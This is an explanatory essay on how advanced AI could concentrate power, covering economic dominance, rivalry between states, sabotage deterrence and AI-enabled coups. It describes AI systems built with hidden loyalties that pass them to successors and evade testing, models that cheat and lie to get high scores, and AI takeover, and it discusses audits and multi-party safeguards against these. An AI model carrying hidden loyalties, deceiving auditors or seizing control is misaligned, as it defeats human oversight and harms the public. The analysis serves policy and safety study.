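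Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an even more favourable case for the leader, in which growth speeds up. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. In the paper's simple model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and the gap widens without limit. Forethought admits that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

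Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output would face a bloc with three-quarters. To dominate, it would first have to pass 50%, alone or with allies. Forethought thinks this is possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would bring the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half. No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would slow the leading country's own growth. But Forethought argues that the slowdown might not last long, and that a country might accept a few weeks of it in exchange for dominance. Its allies might hesitate because they could be excluded later. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25.

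Forethought takes copying most seriously. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and if an AI told German engineers how to build better robots, those robots would stay in Germany. A government could stop this only by banning its companies from making very profitable sales. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that leaks would decline once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could join the staff.

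Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a determined effort to prevent copying. It says that effort might come from an American-led alliance that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind, or from a small group that had taken over its own government and used obedient AI to control the economy. In the second case, concentration of power at home would make dominance abroad possible. A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar energy and materials in space, although that would require technology that doesn't exist yet.

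### What rivalry does to power at home

Waltz's and Cox's theories can be combined to argue that pressure from abroad may change how a country organises production, which may then change who has power over its government.

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell predicted that constant fear of war would bring "specialists on violence" to power in place of businessmen and politicians. These specialists would also have to be good at managing industry and public opinion. Elections and parliaments might survive as symbols but would decide little.

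Secrecy is one way this could happen. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. Harry Truman did not learn the details until he became president in April 1945. The project depended on its workers, but few knew enough to refuse to build a bomb. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people, and if the LessWrong commenter is right, it would be safest from spies once it no longer needed any people.

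Rivalry also gives governments a reason to support particular companies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. In AI, a government worried about losing would probably give money to the developer already in the lead, because splitting it among five developers would help none of them much. China has spent more than $150 billion on its AI supply chain since 2014, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

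The need for speed can remove people's chances to object. The Emirates build quickly partly because officials can order state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. In the United States, a similar project needs the agreement of utilities, grid operators, landowners and local governments. Each can delay the project, but each also has a say in it. Speed doesn't always require autocracy, since OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that shorter reviews may miss environmental risks. Neighbours would also have less time to organise.

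The Cold War is the best test of Lasswell's prediction, and the United States did not become a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that Americans' distrust of government limited taxes and conscription and left most weapons production to private companies. Military spending fell from about 14% of national output in 1953 to around 5% in the late 1970s. But Lasswell was partly right, because the same rivalry produced the loyalty investigations of the 1950s and intelligence agencies that Congress barely supervised until the mid-1970s.

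Rivalry between states has sometimes forced rulers to treat people better. The legal historian Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that American officials worried about Soviet propaganda on racism. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that school segregation was damaging the country abroad, and two years later the court ruled it unconstitutional. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, largely because 18-year-olds could be drafted.

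A country competing in AI also needs researchers, who can leave. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's best AI researchers, but the United States attracts more of the most talented ones. This gives the Chinese government some reason to make life attractive for researchers and the American government a reason to let them in. Either government could also try to stop its own researchers from leaving. Only a small, well-paid group benefits from this competition for talent.

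These examples suggest that rivalry restrains rulers when they need broad support to compete. Soldiers, taxpayers and foreign opinion mattered in 1952 and 1971. If AI did most of the fighting and producing, rivalry would continue, but rulers would have much less to gain from popular support. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make this argument about authoritarian governments. It also applies to democracies, though they would start with courts and elections that could slow the concentration of power.

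### Rivalry as a danger and as an excuse

Some writers think rivalry between states is more dangerous than concentration of power inside them, because it could lead to war or to AI that nobody controls. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argue that no great power could safely let another build AI far beyond human ability, because the winner might use it to dominate everyone, and a state rushing to catch up might lose control of its own system.

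*Superintelligence Strategy* expects threatened states to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, through strikes on data centres. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. The paper recommends that governments make the situation more stable rather than try to escape it, by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities. It opposes a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence because China would notice the huge buildings and might attack them. It also recommends that governments keep track of advanced chips and stop terrorists from getting dangerous models.

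Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to see and retaliation is almost certain. A decisive advance in AI might be better software inside a data centre that looks unchanged from a satellite. Spies could miss it or raise a false alarm, and a developer that had copied its weights elsewhere could recover from an attack. Iran's strikes in the Gulf show that states will attack data centres, but those strikes were part of a wider war and don't show that a state would start a war to stop a training run.

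The strategy could also concentrate power at home. To protect a project from sabotage, a government would have to vet staff, restrict access to the buildings and decide who may own large numbers of chips. But the threat of sabotage would help keep at least two great powers in existence. A person who falls out with one government can sometimes find safety under another, which would no longer be possible if one country had won completely.

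A close race also leaves less time for caution. A developer with a six-month lead can spend a month on extra tests and still be ahead, while one with a two-week lead can't. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger rose when there were more teams and when teams knew more about each other's progress. The second result is awkward for Hendrycks and his co-authors, who want rivals to see enough to feel safe.

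Other writers suspect that companies use the rivalry with China to avoid limits on their own power. In April 2018 a photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a Senate hearing. As a response to calls to break up Facebook, they included the argument that this would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to shield AI companies from state laws and let them train models on copyrighted work. It warned that if Chinese developers could use such work freely and American ones could not, the AI race would effectively be over.

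An argument can serve a company's interests and still be true, so it helps to ask who would be harmed by the proposed measure. Export controls on chips reduce Nvidia's sales and China's computing power, so they are at least aimed at the rival. An exemption from copyright takes money from American authors, and an exemption from state laws takes a decision away from American voters, but neither reduces China's supply of chips. The case for these exemptions depends on how close the race is and how much difference they would make, and the companies asking for them supply much of the evidence on both questions.

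A similar problem arose in the Cold War, when the rivalry was real but some claims about it were false. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" that he said favoured the Soviet Union. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had given some of the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's government then built about a thousand more American long-range missiles.

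## How a small group could seize power, and whether it must own the AI

Weapons that a government builds against foreign rivals can also help somebody overthrow it. In a coup, a small group inside the state, usually soldiers, illegally removes the government and takes its place. In an executive coup, a president or prime minister seizes powers that the law denies them. Both have so far needed many people to cooperate, and advanced AI could make most of those people unnecessary.

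### Why coups have needed many people

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of coups fail. Singh explains why with a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. When a coup begins, an officer in a distant barracks has to join it, resist it or wait. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that he can hardly tell whether the coup will succeed, and that picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. He may therefore care more about who will win than about who should.

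Suppose he values being on the losing side at −100, because the winners may shoot him. He prefers the government, so he values being on the winning side at 30 if the government survives but only 10 if the coup succeeds. If the coup succeeds with probability p, joining it is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) to him, and resisting it is worth 30(1 − p) − 100p. Joining is therefore better for him when p is above 0.54. If he valued losing at 0, he would join only if p were above 0.75, so his fear of losing makes him more willing to help overthrow a government he prefers.

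Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, for instance by taking over the television station and announcing a new government. Singh finds a strong correlation between success and the ability to project control in this way. But plotters with strong support find it easier to capture a television station and might have won without it, so the correlation doesn't show that projecting control causes success. Sutton, who reviewed the book, recommends its data and its case studies from Ghana even to readers who don't accept the theory.

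The Soviet coup of August 1991 fits Singh's account well. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, who climbed onto a tank and called for resistance. Viewers of a televised press conference saw the hands of the coup's official leader shaking. Army units hesitated, some changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In a more recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them held back, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done it. Yoon denied giving the order.

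Established democracies almost never have coups. A LessWrong post, *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, attributes this to professional norms, the number of people who can veto a decision, and general agreement about who the legitimate government is. Autocrats rely more on having one armed force watch another. The democratic protections all depend on a plotter needing the cooperation of many humans.

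### When some of the soldiers are machines

AI could help someone plotting a coup long before it replaced the whole army. Suppose an army has ten brigades, and everyone expects the side with six of them to win. A general who commands one brigade must win over five others, whose commanders are all waiting to see what the rest will do. If four of the others are drones that obey him, he starts with five brigades and needs only one more. The remaining commanders know this, so each has a reason to join him quickly. A fifth drone brigade would give him six without the support of any other commander.

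He may not need a majority either. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions, usually of several hundred soldiers each, have sometimes seized a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways AI could make a coup easier. It focuses on AI systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

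The first is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution. A president might insist that military AI put his orders above the law. He could also carry out an executive coup without the army, by using loyal AI in the ministries to watch opponents and censor the news. After a coup, AI could keep the economy running through a general strike. The new ruler could also replace the people who had helped him, leaving nobody in a position to remove him.

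The second risk factor is a hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users and obey the law but secretly works for one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to create such systems, particularly if AI has replaced most of their staff. A chief executive could then tell the existing AI to make the next generation loyal to him, and no other person would need to know. The new systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors. An army that later bought them might miss the loyalty even after thorough testing.

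The third is exclusive access. If only a few officials or executives can use the most capable system, they can plan, persuade and design weapons better than anyone trying to stop them. A company can have good reasons to restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 to keep it from attackers, but the restriction also leaves the company with abilities that others lack.

Exclusive access may lead to the other two. An executive who can do without his engineers no longer has around him the people most likely to notice that he is changing a model's loyalties. People still directed nearly all of the research at Anthropic in late 2026, according to figures the company has published, so a chief executive there would have needed accomplices or colleagues who failed to notice what he was doing.

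### Taking control without title

None of the three risk factors requires the plotter to own the AI. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. That person changed what the model told the public for some hours, even though the company owned it.

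80,000 Hours adds hacking as a route to military AI. A country or company far better than others at cyberattacks might break into many weapons systems at once and disable them or use them itself. 80,000 Hours also considers a group with so much more skilled AI labour than everyone else that it could talk others into giving up power or secretly build its own forces. The organisation admits that this last idea sounds like science fiction.

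A small group might not need a coup to seize power. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told 80,000 Hours that courts, parliaments and other checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that a group with a vast AI workforce might get round them. In one scenario she described, Americans keep voting, mostly for whoever offers them the most money, and are content because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The gradual loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make this easier, although in their account nobody needs to plot to seize power.

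### One author's estimates

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The post, written for the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

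Anyone who doubts these assumptions would expect a lower overall figure. A reader who gives the first an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first holds, would put this outcome at 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%, plus the chance that it happens even if an assumption fails. That reader would not necessarily be more optimistic, because AI systems that are not aligned might take power for themselves.

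Heads of government play a part in over half of this 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocratic country gets ahead of its democratic rivals in AI. In the other, a democracy's elected leader forms an alliance with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. Their share is lower mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the threat and could act against it.

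These numbers are largely one person's judgement. According to nonplus, they combine gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a question into parts can expose a weak step in an argument, but it doesn't add evidence. If a route has four steps, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a 24% chance. At 60% per step the total is 13%, and at 80% it is 41%. Few people could say which of the three per-step numbers is right for a step that has never happened.

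The ranking of the routes is easier to defend than the exact estimates. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also considers a private company less likely to dominate the world than a government project or a group of governments, because the company's own government starts with far more force and can monitor the company. This support is hardly independent, since Forethought also published nonplus's estimates. But the June order on Anthropic's models also supports this ranking, because the government stopped a leading company's sales with a letter. The order is weaker evidence about a company that had prepared in secret and intended to resist.

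The autocratic route is harder to judge. China is the only autocracy with leading AI developers, and its companies owned only a small share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An estimate for the rest of the century must allow for large changes in that share, which nobody can forecast well.

### What each route needs

The table compares what each of seven routes would need. The entries are inferences from how each route is supposed to work. The last column is about power over the whole world, since a group can seize one country without being ahead of any other.

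| Route | Legal ownership of the AI | Day-to-day control of the systems | State authority | Lead over foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies | No, he can give owners orders | Yes, through officials at first | Already has it | Yes |
| Elected leader with an AI company | No, the chief executive's help is enough | Yes, the company provides it | Leader already has it | Yes |
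| Elected leader with loyal AI in the army and ministries | No | Yes | Already has it, then exceeds it | Yes |
| Company leader using hidden loyalties | Useful for keeping his job | Yes, in secret | Gains it in the coup | Yes |
| Military officers | No | Yes, of weapons | Have part of it | Yes |
| Hackers | No | Yes, by breaking in | No, unless they go on to govern | Yes, at least in cyberattack |
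| Oligarchs under continuing elections | Yes, for income and influence | Partly, through managers | Influence is enough | Yes |

Every route to power requires some control of the AI systems, which comes from being able to give them instructions that they will follow and that nobody else can cancel. Most of the plotters also need state authority, which they either have at the start or must seize, because whoever holds it can cut off electricity, arrest people and command armies. Legal ownership is essential only to the oligarchs, who depend on income from the AI and on courts that protect their property.

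Ownership still matters to a company leader because it can protect his control from colleagues. If Meta's directors discovered a plot by Mark Zuckerberg, they could not simply dismiss him, because he has the votes to replace them. Anthropic's trust leaves Dario Amodei less secure. But shares would not give either man the staff or AI systems he would need to carry out a plot.

An alliance between an elected leader and an AI company is dangerous because it combines the leader's power to direct the army and the prosecutors with the company's ability to change how the AI behaves. Ian Bremmer's worry about governments and technology companies merging their power therefore seems better founded than the fear of a company acting alone. One weakness of such an alliance is that the partners would have to trust each other, since whichever one controlled the AI's loyalties could later get rid of the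 other.

### Why an attempt might fail

Rival companies hinder anyone who needs exclusive access, at least while the leading developers stay as close together as Cotra found them in June 2026. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that competition among several developers makes a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models reduce the likelihood further. He wants people to use each company's AI to check the others. He would change his mind if he believed that a single model could by itself pose a serious risk of human extinction.

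Competition works best against a company leader who builds hidden loyalties into the company's AI, because a rival's equally good model has a fair chance of finding them. It does much less against a head of government. A president who can order every supplier to make its military AI obey him may command every drone even if five competing companies supply the AI.

Weapons are also spread among many owners. American civilians have nearly 400 million guns, the states have their own National Guard units, and several other countries have nuclear weapons. But Singh's theory suggests that scattered weapons offer little protection until their owners expect others to use theirs. An AI that read people's messages could find the organisers of a resistance before that expectation formed. Stead and Hobbs warn that AI may help attackers more than defenders, in which case a small force could beat a larger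 one. Foreign nuclear weapons are a stronger check, though mainly on a group that tries to rule other countries.

Armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. War can make adoption much faster. Ukraine built a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than a million in 2024, though people still piloted nearly all of them. Slow military adoption would give democracies some years to set rules, but it would offer less protection against an executive coup, because ministries can install software much faster than armies can replace soldiers.

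The plotters' AI might also disobey them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed remedies. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

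A general who shared his doubts would face a new form of Singh's problem, because he could not be sure which side his own drones would take. This should deter careful plotters, but reckless ones might still start a coup with AI they wrongly believed they controlled. The objection also doesn't affect nonplus's 23% figure, which is based on the assumption that somebody has made AI obedient.

A more hopeful reason to expect a power grab to fail, according to 80,000 Hours, is that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now. Generals, billionaires and members of parliament all have reason to stop a peer from making them irrelevant. But they would have to notice in time, and they might get their information from the plotters' AI.

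### Safeguards and the needs they remove

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules for the legitimate use of their systems and enforce them internally. A rule could forbid anyone, including the chief executive, from training a model to favour a particular person. Such a rule would limit day-to-day control only if someone other than the chief executive could enforce it.

One way to make it harder for a small group to seize power is to require several people to approve any important change. If three of five officials must agree before a company alters a model's loyalties, the smallest group that can make the change rises from one person to three. The approvers must be free to refuse, since three subordinates who can lose their jobs overnight add little protection.

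Audits are meant to find hidden loyalties, which a company leader would need to keep secret. An Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence that they can work. Researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An auditor with only a customer's access may therefore miss a great deal, and a more capable model might hide its aims better.

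Several audits are better than one only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If each audit has a 60% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one of three independent audits finds it is 94% (1 − 0.4³). If all three auditors rely on the same AI tool and therefore miss the same loyalties, the chance stays at 60%.

Sharing access to the best AI systems removes a small group's advantage over the rest of its country. A legislature with AI as good as the president's could check his claims, and independent researchers could look for abuses. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the ten-brigade example, a company that secretly controlled four brigades would fall short of the six it needed if other suppliers provided the rest and their commanders resisted. However, wider access is dangerous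 when the same system can help criminals hack into hospitals.

Buying AI from several suppliers does not protect against a commander whom all the systems openly obey. Some writers therefore propose AI that puts the law above its user's orders. Such AI would let a president use his lawful authority but not exceed it. In South Korea, for example, the constitution requires the president to end martial law when a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Drones trained to follow the law could have refused to keep lawmakers from voting, as many human soldiers in effect did.

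A ruler can still change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, after the Nazis had arrested or driven away the Communist members and filled the building with stormtroopers. AI that looked only at the result of the vote would have obeyed him from then on. It might have refused if it had been trained to judge whether the vote was fair, but whoever trained it to judge such questions would have had great power over governments. The LessWrong post suggests giving different AI systems different allegiances so that they check each other, which would at least prevent any one developer from having that power.

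These measures would do little to constrain the autocrat in nonplus's other large route, because he can ignore the rules, dismiss the auditors and decide what the law is. The most foreign governments can do is try to deny him a lead over his rivals, through export controls on chips or by developing AI faster themselves. If they choose faster development, they may put AI into their own armies and ministries before deciding whose orders it should refuse.
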